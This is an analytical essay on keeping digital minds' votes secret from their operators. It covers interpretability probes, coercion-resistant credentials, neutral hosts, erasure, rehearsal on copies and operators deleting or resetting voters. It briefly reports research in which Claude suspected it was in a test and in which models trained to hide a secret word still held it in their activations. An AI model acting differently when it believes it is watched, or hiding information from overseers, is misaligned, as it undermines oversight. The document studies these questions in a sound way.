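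It is less certain that the probes would work as well on an emulated brain. Political views in language models are easy to recover with a simple weighted sum, and Kim and colleagues gained almost nothing from more complicated probes. Nobody knows whether the same is true of a complete human brain. People's brains also differ in their wiring, so a probe trained on one person's emulation might be useless on another's. A thousand AI voters, however, may share one underlying model, in which case their operator could use the same probe on all of them. The same would be true of a thousand copies of a single emulation.

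Natural language autoencoders would be harder to transfer to an emulation. They start from a copy of the language model under study, which already works with text and activations of the right form. An emulation has no comparable part that an engineer could extract and retrain to describe the rest.

An operator could record an emulation's vote without being able to interpret any of its political thoughts, because the emulation would still have to express the vote. To mark a simulated ballot with an emulated hand, its simulated motor neurons would have to send commands, and software would have to turn those commands into a mark that the operator could record.

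### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

Election researchers have worked for decades on the related problem of protecting online voters from coercion. Some online systems publish every encrypted ballot so that voters can check that theirs arrived. The encryption combines each vote with a random number, so two Yes votes do not look the same. But a voter who keeps the random number can sell it. The buyer encrypts "Yes" with the same number and checks whether the result matches the published ballot.

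Receipt-freeness, which Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra proposed in 1994, prevents voters from proving how they voted. But a coercer could still order a voter to abstain or to hand over the secret key needed to vote. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2013) address these demands in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*. They call a system coercion-resistant if the coercer cannot feasibly determine whether the voter has complied.

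One solution is to let voters lie convincingly. Each voter has a real credential, a secret code that authorises a vote, and can make fake ones that look the same. A voter under pressure hands over a fake, and votes cast with it are never counted.

In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) tested a version that starts with in-person registration. An official checks the voter's identity and provides a ticket for a private booth, where nobody may use an electronic device. To make the real credential, the voter scans the ticket at a kiosk, which prints a code and a symbol. The voter then chooses an envelope with the same symbol and scans its code, and the kiosk prints two more codes. To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first, and the kiosk prints everything at once.

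The order of these steps separates a real credential from a fake. To prove to the voter that a credential is real, the kiosk must commit itself by printing its first code before the voter chooses an envelope. If the voter shows it the envelope first, the kiosk can make up a proof that fits. The finished papers pass the same checks, so only someone who watched the printing can tell them apart. The voter puts a private mark on each to remember which is which.

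At home, the voter activates the real credential on a trusted device and can give a fake one to the coercer. When the coercer votes with the fake, the system appears to accept the vote. Before the count, the election authorities shuffle the encrypted ballots so that nobody can connect them to voters. They then compare the credentials, still encrypted, with a list of the real ones. They silently discard any ballot without a match, and the coercer sees only the final totals.

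Merino and colleagues tried this with 150 people recruited in a Boston park. Of these, 120 learned about fake credentials and 30 formed a control group. Among the 120, 96 per cent understood what the fakes were for and 53 per cent said they would make them in a real election, but 10 per cent mistakenly cast their mock vote with a fake. Of all 150, 83 per cent created and used their credentials correctly without help.

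About a quarter of participants reported that they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote-buying, most often by a family member. These participants trusted the new system about as much as paper ballots at a polling station. The study lasted about half an hour per person, so it could not show whether people would remember months later which credential was real. It also probably missed some sceptics, since a few people declined to take part because they opposed online voting.

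A 10 per cent error rate is serious because the system discards these votes without notifying anyone. The errors may also fall mainly on one side, since people who disagree with a coercer have the most reason to carry a fake. If all 600 of the town's digital opponents used fakes and 10 per cent made this mistake, their side would lose 60 votes, cutting a winning margin of 100 to 40. A digital voter might be less likely than a person to confuse two codes, but it has a more basic problem.

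### Why fake credentials fail on the operator's hardware

The scheme depends on a moment the coercer cannot observe and a secret the voter can keep afterwards. A digital mind on its operator's hardware may have neither. The operator could watch the exchange with the kiosk or later search the voter's memory for which credential was real, and a fake credential is useless once the coercer knows it is fake. In the experiments with secret words, training the models not to reveal the word did not keep it out of their activations.

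Estonia's online elections instead let a person replace a vote cast under pressure by voting again later. Merino and colleagues point out that this fails if the coercer stays with the voter, or keeps the voter's device, until voting closes. It would also fail against an operator, who is always in that position.

The system has an extension for people who cannot hide even a piece of paper. In the booth, these voters can assign their real vote to a representative, such as a political party, and leave with only fake credentials. This would remove the need to hide an object, but a digital voter would still remember what it had done. To vote freely, it needs a private place to run, a way to return without the secret, or both.

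### Moving the voter to a neutral host

The closest equivalent of a polling station would be a neutral host, a computer run by an electoral commission or another body with no stake in the result. The operator would pause the voter and send its current state to the host. The host would check the state against the electoral register, restart the voter, give it the ballot and return the voter to the operator once it had voted. If the thousand digital voters shared one underlying model, the host would need only one copy of that model, plus each voter's own memories.

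The voter would have to trust the host instead of the operator. This gives the host a lot of power, because a dishonest one could read every digital vote in the election. A dishonest host could also keep copies of the voters, which Bostrom and Shulman argue can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The electorate could split the work among several hosts, using methods that let them compute jointly without any one of them holding readable data. These methods require the hosts to exchange very large amounts of data, and the hosts could still read the votes if enough of them cooperated.

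A neutral host protects only what happens while the voter is there. The operator keeps a record of the state it sent, including all the voter's opinions up to that point. When the voter returns, the operator may be able to find the memory of the vote. The operator could also alter the voter before sending it to the host. A check against the register would detect this only if the host had a trustworthy earlier record to compare with the voter's current state.

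### Sealing the hardware or encrypting the mind

Sealed hardware would let the voter stay in the operator's building. Some processors can already run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read with ordinary software. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, using a key its manufacturer installed. An electoral commission could check this statement and release the ballot only to a voter running inside a genuine protected area.

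With sealed hardware, the voter has to trust the manufacturer and whoever approved the program. The operator can still see when the voter is running, how long it takes and roughly how it uses memory, and these details could differ between a Yes and a No if the programmers were careless. Researchers have also extracted secrets from several makes of sealed processor by attaching equipment to them, and an operator that has the machine could spend as long as it wanted trying. Sealed hardware is therefore more convincing if the machine is kept in a commission's building rather than the firm's.

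Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything, so no one would have to trust the processor to keep the data secret. In principle, an operator could run a voter's whole deliberation this way and learn neither the thoughts nor the vote. The voter would have to trust whoever held the decryption key, but several institutions could share it so that none could use it alone. The operator would still learn when the computation ran and how large it was.

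Encrypted computation usually takes between a thousand and a million times as long as ordinary computation, depending on the task, the method and the hardware. At 10,000 times, ten minutes of deliberation would take about 69 days, and at a million times it would take 19 years. Specialised chips are reducing the slowdown, but encrypting a complete mind is impractical at these speeds. Encrypting only the final choice would be much faster, but the operator could then read the deliberation that led to it.

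Encryption also leaves the operator with a readable version of the voter before the vote and another afterwards, unless the voter stays encrypted for its whole life.

### Forgetting the vote

A digital voter, unlike a human one, could reliably forget how it voted. The host would save the voter's state just before giving it the ballot. After the vote, the host would delete the state that contained the memory and send back the saved one, with a note that the voter had taken part. Even an operator that could read the voter's every thought would find no record of the vote. The voter also could not sell proof of its vote or reveal it under threat.

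Erasure therefore suits digital minds better than fake credentials do, because it works for a voter that cannot keep a secret. It depends on the host to delete every copy. Erasure would stop a threat based on reading the vote, but it leaves the voter's earlier opinions untouched, so the operator could still list its likely opponents. The operator could also question or copy the returned voter to estimate how it voted. Preventing such predictions needs other safeguards.

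A voter that forgot the private session could not check later that its vote was counted correctly, or report that somebody in the booth had pressured it. Both would have to happen before the erasure, with independent observers able to record a complaint without recording the vote. The voter would also lose any careful thinking it had done in the session, including a change of mind. Some people would also say that the version that voted was a separate individual, whose existence the host had ended. Letting voters deliberate at length beforehand and keeping the private session short would reduce the loss, but would let the operator read more of the deliberation.

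The voter must also believe that the arrangement works, and a digital mind may have good reason to doubt it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that emulates a mind called Emma and secretly places her in virtual situations to test her safety. If Emma knew about such tests, she could not be sure that a polling booth was real, and she might vote as she thought the testers wanted. The suspicion that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude suggests that the concern is already more than theoretical. An electoral law could forbid operators to stage fake elections, but the voter would have to trust them to obey it.

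### When inspection protects people

Reading a digital mind can also prevent harm, and a general right to an unreadable mind would make that harder. Bostrom and Shulman argue that some AIs with dangerous or criminal aims may need close surveillance. They add that an operator could imprison, mistreat, copy or kill digital minds inside a private computer without anyone noticing, and suggest something like child protective services. Encryption that kept the operator out of a mind might also keep out inspectors who could help it. Bostrom and Shulman even consider regulating private thought, because a sufficiently capable AI might create other conscious beings in its own mind and abuse them.

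Ballot secrecy need not conflict much with inspection during the act of voting itself. A voter on an isolated host can send out only a ballot, which in a referendum with a blank option gives one of three answers. If the host then erases the session, the voter cannot retain a plan made during it. Inspectors could examine the voter before and after the session without seeing the vote. Many countries let at least some prisoners vote in secret, although prison staff may search their cells and read much of their post.

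Inspection and ballot secrecy are harder to reconcile when the voter isn't voting. An inspector looking for dangerous intentions would have to examine the voter's goals and beliefs, including its political opinions. If the inspector worked for the operator, safety checks would also give the operator a list of its opponents.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to a private computer and report whether criminal activity was taking place. It would then discard its memories of the inspection, which a human inspector could not do. Its source code could be open so that everyone could check how it worked. They cite earlier work by Shulman in 2010 and by the economist Robin Hanson in 2016.

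A yes-or-no verdict can reveal a vote in a two-way referendum, because each carries at most one bit of information. An inspector secretly built to report "criminal" for every No voter would reveal all the votes without breaking the rule that it may give only a verdict. Publishing the inspector's code helps prevent this, provided somebody can confirm that the inspector is running that code. If the code contains a trained model, people may be able to see every number in the model and still not know what makes it report a crime.

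An honest inspector could also leak some information about how people vote. Suppose it wrongly reported 2 per cent of the town's 400 digital supporters (8 voters) and 4 per cent of the 600 opponents (24 voters), perhaps because opponents of the firm sounded more hostile. A reported voter would have a 75 per cent chance of being an opponent, compared with 60 per cent for a digital voter chosen at random. This is much less than a direct reading would reveal, but frequent inspections with different questions could reveal more. An election authority would want to fix the questions in advance, limit how often anyone could ask them, test the error rates across political groups, and send the verdicts to someone other than the operator.

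If a forgetting inspector ran on the firm's own hardware, the firm could read the inspector's memory before it forgot anything. The inspector therefore needs a neutral host or sealed hardware as much as the voter does.

Bradley and Saad doubt that safety and decent treatment will be easy to reconcile. They argue that the usual methods of making an AI safe, including confinement, surveillance and changes to its goals, could seriously wrong any system that merits moral consideration. They don't claim these wrongs are unavoidable, but they think developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

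Their argument would apply especially strongly to a mind that qualified to vote, because any such mind would very likely merit moral consideration. If a mind is so dangerous that its operator must read all its thoughts, an electorate might reasonably wait before giving it a vote. But the operator should not decide this, since it could easily disenfranchise its opponents by declaring them dangerous.

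### Inner thought and the law

Human rights law already gives inner thought stronger protection than most kinds of privacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets states restrict the expression of beliefs to protect public safety, but not freedom of thought itself. The committee that monitors the treaty interprets this to mean that nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts. These rules date from a time when no state could read thoughts directly. Applied literally to digital minds, they might stop even an inspector from looking for abuse. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly include freedom of thought among the rights that would need adapting for very capable AIs.

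Newer laws deal with devices that measure the brain. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information from it. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws cover. Both states define neural data as information from measuring a person's central or peripheral nervous system.

A digital mind has no nervous system in the ordinary sense, so its activations would probably fall outside these definitions, and the operator would more likely own them as company data. Extending the definitions would be simple, but much of privacy law also allows a company to use sensitive data if the person consents. A mind that depends on the operator to keep running would find it hard to refuse, just as a tenant with the right to vote in secret could still be pressured by a landlord to give it up. A useful election rule would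 therefore forbid the operator to read or record the vote even with the voter's permission.

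## Keeping the operator from learning the vote from copies and totals

A voter can hide the act of voting very well by marking its ballot on a neutral host and then forgetting that it did so. Its operator may still discover the likely vote by asking a copy of the voter or by working backwards from the published results.

### How a rehearsal works

The operator can start a copy from the voter's latest saved state, give the copy the ballot paper, record its answer and delete it. The original may never know. Even if the original votes in complete secrecy on polling day, the operator already has a good idea of its choice.

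A firm that can run 1,000 minds at once could pause all its voters and run a copy of each to see how it would vote, all in the time it takes to fill in one ballot. It could also do this without copies, by putting the question to the voter itself and then resetting the voter to the moment before.

Suppose the firm in the town rehearses the vote of each of its 1,000 digital voters, and each rehearsal has a 90 per cent chance of being right. It flags 540 of the 600 opponents and mistakenly flags 40 of the 400 supporters as opponents. Of the 580 voters on its list, 93 per cent are opponents, compared with 60 per cent of all 1,000.

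Repeating the rehearsal helps only up to a point. If a voter's thinking includes chance steps, so that it would vote No nine times out of ten, a single rehearsal matches its real vote 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). After a hundred rehearsals, the firm could see that the voter strongly leans towards No, and a prediction of No would be right 90 per cent of the time. More rehearsals can't improve on that, because chance also affects the real vote. Nor can they reveal the effect of a conversation the voter has after the firm copies it.

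### When obeying no longer protects the voter

Under open voting, a tenant could avoid eviction by voting as the landlord wished. A digital voter loses that option when the firm rehearses the vote on a copy. If the copy answers No, the voter goes on the firm's list and is punished for how it was inclined to vote, even if it then gets scared and votes Yes in the booth.

If nothing the voter does in the booth changes its risk of punishment, the threat gives it no reason to obey, provided it knows it is in the booth. But the copy also believes it is voting, so the voter may not know which it is. Suppose the firm punishes exactly those voters whose copies answer No, and the voter has the same stakes as the earlier tenant, with $5,000 to lose and $200 to gain from voting freely. A voter that cares what happens to the original does better to obey if it thinks there is more than about a 4 per cent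 chance that it is the copy.

Even a voter certain that it is the original may hesitate. Its position resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already predicted the choice and acted on that prediction. Some philosophers would advise the voter to follow its own view, since it can't change what the copy answered. Others would advise it to obey, since voters who obey are mostly those whose copies obeyed.

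An electoral commission could help voters recognise the real ballot by adding a digital signature that only the commission can produce and giving them the means to check it. A voter could then plan to answer Yes to any unsigned ballot and vote freely on the signed one. The firm might respond by altering the voter's memory of what a valid signature looks like. It could also avoid ballots and ask a copy of the voter for its opinion in what seems to be an ordinary conversation.

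### How well AI predicts people's votes

Nobody can copy a human voter, so the nearest evidence comes from AI models that use information about people to imitate them. How well the models imitate people depends heavily on that information.

Simulating a voter from only a few demographic facts predicts their vote poorly. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) tested this on 2,882 Americans who had reported their vote in the 2024 presidential election. Given ten facts about each person, such as education, income and race, GPT-4.1 identified the vote correctly 61.0 per cent of the time. A standard statistical model was correct 64.8 per cent of the time, and guessing Kamala Harris for everybody would have been correct 53 per cent of the time.

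Political attachments are much more informative. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, predicted individual votes in Germany's 2017 election and found that the party a person identified with was by far the strongest predictor. When they removed it, every method they tested did worse. Language models trained for the task on a large, representative sample of voters did about as well as ordinary statistical methods.

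People also reveal their politics when they discuss other things. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by their comments on non-political topics. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, the model scored 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for users of a debating site. The Reddit users were probably easier to classify than average, because Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were popular in strongly partisan groups. The model was also more accurate when it reported more confidence, so a patron could act only on the guesses most likely to be right.

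The most detailed imitations start from long interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They originally reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and tests it on 150 questions about subjects such as politics, religion and family.

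| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---:|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But the extra information did not help predict what people did in economic games with real money.

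Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and the simulations 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The simulations' answers matched the people's barely better than answers based on demographic facts alone (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629). The average correlation between a person's answer and the simulation's was only 0.20.

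One likely reason for the difference is that many of the new studies had little to do with the original questions. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because their questions cover similar topics.

Accurate forecasts of an election result are poor evidence that a model can identify individual votes. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) came close to the result of the 2021 Czech election by adding up predictions for 3,880 survey respondents. They did not assume the individual predictions were accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The models' training data also extended past the election, so it may have included the result.

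A rehearsal should do better than any of these methods because it uses the voter itself. In the two-week retest, people contradicted about a fifth of their own earlier answers, which suggests where a rehearsal's limits might lie. Some of those contradictions probably came from careless answering, and a considered vote may be more stable. An operator can also copy the voter an hour before the vote instead of two weeks before.

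### Whether a good guess is as bad as disclosure

Mainz and colleagues argue that when AI can infer a vote accurately, the practical consequences are the same as in open voting, because people who punish voters don't wait for certainty. They conclude that the ballot is no longer secret in practice for voters whom AI can predict with confidence.

Their example is Mary, a tenant in a Catholic apartment complex who hides her progressive views from her neighbours but expresses them online. After a referendum on banning same-sex marriage, her landlord hires a data company, which estimates a 92 per cent chance that she voted against the ban. In one version, he tells the other tenants, who stop speaking to her. In another, he evicts her, citing something trivial such as a late rent payment. A law against political evictions would not help her much, because he never gives the real reason.

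One objection is that a guess is deniable. Mary can claim to have voted for the ban, and nobody can prove otherwise. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, think that treating a probable vote as a revealed one overstates the risk to privacy. American campaigns already know a lot about individual voters, including their party registration, and there is no clear point at which a guess becomes a revelation. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025) even argues that very detailed AI predictions could be good for electoral democracy.

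Deniability would help Mary if the landlord had to justify the eviction in court, or if a neighbour wanted to believe her, but not against a landlord who is satisfied with 92 per cent. Mainz and colleagues are therefore right about the harm to Mary, but "identical" is too strong. Under open voting, she could keep her home by voting for the ban. Here her vote doesn't affect the company's estimate, so she may as well vote as she likes. Saying less online would have protected her. Inference from a profile puts more pressure on what people say between elections than on how they vote, although Mainz and colleagues point out that punishment after one election may change how people vote in the next.

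A digital voter would find it harder to deny how it voted. It could claim to be one of the 40 supporters the firm flagged by mistake, but further rehearsals would expose many false claims. If it has forgotten its vote, it can't say what the vote was. Mary could have protected herself by keeping quiet, but a digital voter can't, because a copy would draw on opinions the voter had never expressed.

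### What published totals reveal

Election results can reveal how people voted even if nobody tries to predict their votes. If everyone in a published subtotal voted No, anyone with a list of those voters knows how each of them voted. Ten independent voters who each have a 60 per cent chance of voting No will all vote No about 0.6 per cent of the time, but ten copies of one mind that always agree will be unanimous every time, so a subtotal for just those ten always reveals how each copy voted.

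For independent voters, Kuriwaki and colleagues calculate the expected number of exposed votes in a subtotal as

*E*[*R*] = *N* × (*w*₁ᴺ + *w*₂ᴺ + …)

where *N* is the number of voters and each *w* is the chance that a voter picks a particular option. If 70 per cent of people favour one side, the expected number drops below 0.01 once the subtotal includes 22 voters. Real exposure is also rare. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020, precinct totals could have revealed a vote for only 19 of about 2.1 million voters. Publishing every anonymous ballot separately would have raised this to 3,492, or 0.17 per cent.

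Copies violate the assumption that votes are independent. The chance of unanimity depends on how many distinct minds are in the subtotal, but a unanimous subtotal exposes every ballot those minds cast. The table shows this for 50 ballots from equal-sized groups of identical copies, with each group 60 per cent likely to vote No.

| Distinct minds | Copies of each | Chance of unanimity | Expected exposed votes |
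|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 10 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.8% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 52% | 26 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Existing minimum reporting sizes are based on the number of ballots. Nevada, New Mexico and Florida withhold breakdowns by voting method below thresholds of 5, 10 or 30 votes, and German officials combine any precinct with fewer than 50 votes with another. For digital voters, the rule would have to count distinct minds. Near-copies would also need special treatment, because if each of ten copies had a 5 per cent chance of departing from the view they shared, all ten would still vote the same way about 60 per cent of the time.

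Mixing copies with other voters gives the copies only limited secrecy. Suppose a subtotal combines 50 identical copies with 50 independent voters who are evenly divided. There will be around 75 No votes if the copies voted No and around 25 if they voted Yes, with a typical variation of only 3 or 4 votes, so anyone who sees the subtotal can tell how the copies voted. Counting the 50 copies with the town's 9,000 humans hides their choice much better. But someone who knew exactly how likely each human was to vote No could still guess the copies' choice correctly about 70 per cent of the time. If that person's estimate of human opinion were typically wrong by one percentage point, they would guess correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

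Mixing voters from several operators has another weakness. An operator can estimate its own voters' total by rehearsal and subtract it from the shared subtotal. With only two operators, each can then work out roughly how the other's voters voted. A larger pool is safer, and in a town with only one operator the pool has to include the human voters.

For the same reason, officials should not report digital votes as a separate category. People cast provisional ballots when officials can't immediately confirm their eligibility. In Maricopa County, these were 0.3 per cent of all ballots. But if officials had published individual ballots, 47 per cent of the voters exposed would have been people who cast provisional ones, because so few people in each precinct had used them.

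Patrons have already used vote totals from small groups to control human voters. Rueda (*Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation*, 2017) argues that vote brokers in Colombia made future payments depend on published results, and that this worked only where results for small groups were available. A member of a human group can disobey and hope that the others will still deliver the result, but identical copies can't, because if one decides to disobey, they all do.

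Larger reporting units can make fraud harder to detect, because observers look for it in detailed results. In *Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?*, Rueda, Grossman and Ge (2025) compared more than 120 countries and found fewer counting irregularities where officials published more detailed results. Random noise, which North Carolina adds to some of its results, might hide small groups. But the overall result has to be exact, since one vote may decide an election. The town could hide its subtotals and let independent observers check them privately, provided none of the observers worked for the operator.

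If officials publish each anonymous ballot in full, an operator could also rehearse a voter's choices in every contest and search the records for the same pattern of answers. On a ballot with many contests, such as Maricopa's with about 60, a match might well be unique. Shuffling the records would not prevent this, and Springer reports in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that in several American states someone could even reverse the shuffle. Publishing a separate total for each contest instead would prevent this matching.

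### Safeguards against rehearsal

A legal ban on rehearsal would be hard to enforce, because the operator can run a copy of the voter on a private computer without changing the voter. If winning the referendum were worth $1 million to the firm and inspectors had a 2 per cent chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to remove the incentive. The firm could also disguise a rehearsal as a routine test for political bias. A ban would still stop operators from openly selling predictions and give employees a specific violation to report.

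Compulsory logs would make the ban easier to enforce. Sealed hardware could record every time someone copied, started or reset a voter, and encryption could prevent the saved state from running anywhere else. The log would have to include resets, or the firm could rehearse the original, then reset it, and leave no record of a copy. It would also have to show what each copy was for, because inspectors could easily overlook rehearsals among the ordinary work. Rehearsing each of the 1,000 voters for ten minutes would take 167 hours of running time, less than 1 per cent of what the firm uses in a day if it runs them all continuously. A simpler rule would freeze copying and resetting around the election, with an exception for emergency repairs that the electoral commission approves. Even then, any readable state saved before the freeze would remain useful to the firm.

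Keeping the question secret until the vote would prevent the firm from rehearsing the exact ballot. Peng and colleagues' weak results for new questions suggest that secrecy could also hamper predictions from a profile. But a firm with copies could rehearse every likely question. It could also wait until the question became public and then rehearse from the state it had sent to the host, in time to punish its opponents. Human and digital voters would lose the chance to debate the proposal, which is a lot to give up for a safeguard that only delays the firm. Secrecy would also be useless in an election whose candidates everyone already knows.

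Giving voters something new to think about is more promising. Before voting on the neutral host, they could hear arguments from both sides and discuss them with other voters. The firm's copies would have missed all of this. If a rehearsal is right with probability *a*, and a fraction *q* of voters change sides during the session whether or not the rehearsal was right about them, its accuracy falls to

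*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

A rehearsal that was 90 per cent accurate at the start would fall to 82 per cent accuracy if one voter in ten changed sides, and to 74 per cent if one in five did. It would become worthless only if half of them changed sides, and a vote that unstable would hardly express anyone's considered judgement. The discussion would also give voters a believable excuse, since any of them might have changed its mind.

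The firm could recover some of the lost accuracy by giving its copies the same arguments the voters heard, so the host would have to keep at least the discussions between voters confidential. The more the discussion changed voters' minds, the more the voters would lose when the host erased the session to protect the ballot.

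## Stopping deletion, resets and rewards from deciding the vote

An operator that has predicted how its digital voters will vote can change the result before polling day by deleting, resetting or replacing some of them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a group of emulations could use such methods to stay loyal to a shared cause. The paper is mainly about productivity and security, but an operator could build a loyal electorate in the same way.

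### Shulman's loyal emulations

Shulman's method starts with one saved state of an emulation. Every copy restarted from that state begins with the same motives and loyalties, so testing a few copies shows what the rest will be like. The tests could include long psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. Once a state passes, the operator can make as many copies as the available hardware can run.

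The copies would start to differ as they had different experiences, so each one works for a short time before the operator deletes it and starts a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman suggests that billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force whose members never drift from their original views. They could defend a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

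In an election, this would be a form of screening, in which the patron keeps, copies or registers only the minds it expects to vote its way.

Shulman assumes that emulations are cheap to copy and can do almost any human job, and that competition between copies pushes wages down to the cost of hardware. In such a market, even a modest advantage lets one line of emulations outbid the others, and Shulman argues that free deletion gives a large advantage. An employer could save a worker at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour.

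Shulman also assumes that some people would accept deletion if their copies carried on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question did not cover copies that exist side by side.

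The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that restarting everyone from one state wastes what each copy has learned in its own job, because there may be no easy way to merge the copies afterwards. He thinks property rights and contracts would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. But an operator that only wanted votes could avoid most of this waste by storing its experienced workers, running their earlier versions on polling day, and then switching back, losing about a day's work.

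In Shulman's account, copies consent to their own deletion. Emulations that cared about themselves would rather escape, while willing copies can cooperate without courts to enforce their agreements. But an operator that controls the hardware can save, test, copy, restart and delete a mind even if it objects. The operator cannot make the mind willing, so it would have to watch for copies that faked loyalty or worked badly. Unwilling copies are less of a problem in an election, where the operator only needs each one to cast a vote.

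Even real consent to deletion may not mean much. Shulman expects operators to choose people who already accept deletion and to strengthen that attitude through training. Bostrom and Shulman later warned that informed consent does not reliably protect a digital mind if somebody has engineered that consent.

### What a secret ballot can and cannot stop

An operator can use its control over a voter's existence in four ways, and a secret ballot affects only some of them.

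| What the operator does | What it needs to know | What a secret ballot does |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes a voter afterwards | How the voter voted | Removes the reason to obey, if the operator cannot learn the vote in another way |
| Removes an opponent beforehand | The voter's opinion, or only how the group leans | Nothing |
| Resets a voter that has changed its mind | That opinion has moved, in one voter or in the group | Nothing |
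| Rewards support with running time, speed or copies | The vote, or some other sign of support | Prevents payment for the vote, but not for turnout or declared support |

A reset can change the result even if the operator knows nothing about any individual voter. Suppose the town's 1,000 digital voters were evenly divided before the campaign, which then turned 100 of them against the firm. Resetting all 1,000 to their earlier state would turn the firm's 5,050 to 4,950 loss into a win by the same margin. If the firm already resets its minds every month, this reset would look like maintenance.

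Secrecy also fails against a collective threat. The firm could threaten to shut down every digital mind in the town if it loses, and it would need only the published result to know whether to do so. A single independent voter could mostly ignore this threat. Even if everyone expected a tie, one vote among 10,000 would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of deciding the result. For a voter with $5,000 to lose, that is an expected loss of $40, which is less than the $200 that voting freely was worth to the tenant. But fifty identical copies that always vote alike would have about a 38 per cent chance of deciding the result. If each copy reasons that the others will do as it does, its expected loss is about $1,900, so all fifty would obey if voting freely were worth only $200 to each.

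New York's election law already forbids the human version of this threat. In the 90 days before a general election, an employer may not post a notice warning that the business will close or cut wages if a particular candidate wins.

### Winning the referendum by removing voters

The firm's rehearsals flagged 580 digital voters as opponents, 40 of them wrongly. The table compares deleting all 580 with other ways to win. The figures for random choices are averages.

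| What the firm does | For the firm's side | Against |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 4,950 | 5,050 |
| Deletes the 580 flagged minds | 4,910 | 4,510 |
| Deletes 600 minds at random | 4,710 | 4,690 |
| Replaces 51 known opponents with supporters | 5,001 | 4,999 |
| Replaces 85 minds at random with supporters | 5,001 | 4,999 |

The digital voters lean against the firm as a group, so the firm can expect to win once it has deleted more than half of them at random. Deleting 600 gives it about a 90 per cent chance of winning, and deleting 700 raises that to more than 99 per cent. Perfect ballot secrecy does not prevent this, because the firm could learn how the group leans from an opinion poll or the last election result.

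A firm can decide the vote with far fewer replacements than deletions. If it knows who its opponents are, it needs to replace only 51 of them, and if it knows nothing about individual voters, it needs about 85 replacements. Secrecy made the firm delete about five times as many voters, but it increases the number of replacements by only about two-thirds. Shulman's tested saved states would give the firm a ready supply of supporters, unless other rules limit who may create voters.

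### Closing the register

An electoral commission could prevent late replacements by fixing the list of voters before the election. United States law lets states close registration up to 30 days before a federal election. That period would be too short for digital voters, because a firm could create, test and register a thousand of them overnight.

The commission could also require a mind to have existed for a year before it registers. The firm would then have to choose its voters before it knew what the referendum was about. This would help less in an election between established parties, since the firm could screen for party loyalty at any time.

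A one-year rule would exclude many minds that might otherwise qualify. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. Such short-lived minds arguably should not vote anyway. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, follow the philosopher John Rawls in basing personhood on capacities for justice and for pursuing a view of the good, which people exercise over a whole life. They doubt that a system lasting only a few minutes could be a person in this sense. However, the operator decides how long its minds last, so it could keep likely opponents off the register by deleting them in the eleventh month.

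Closing the register also does nothing to keep voters alive until polling day.

### Pausing deletions and resets

The law could forbid operators to delete or reset any registered voter between the day the register closes and the day officials certify the result. US states already face a similar restriction under the National Voter Registration Act, which requires them to finish any systematic removal of ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. They may still remove individuals who have died or asked to be taken off the rolls.

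The stay would also have to cover suspension. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), the legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon propose that any AI recognised as a natural person should have a right to continued existence. This would rule out deletion in most cases but allow reversible suspension to protect the public, with a hearing, a representative for the suspended mind and regular reviews. They argue that suspension does an AI very little harm if its operator preserves its state, because it can later continue where it left off. But a mind suspended over polling day cannot cast its vote in that election later.

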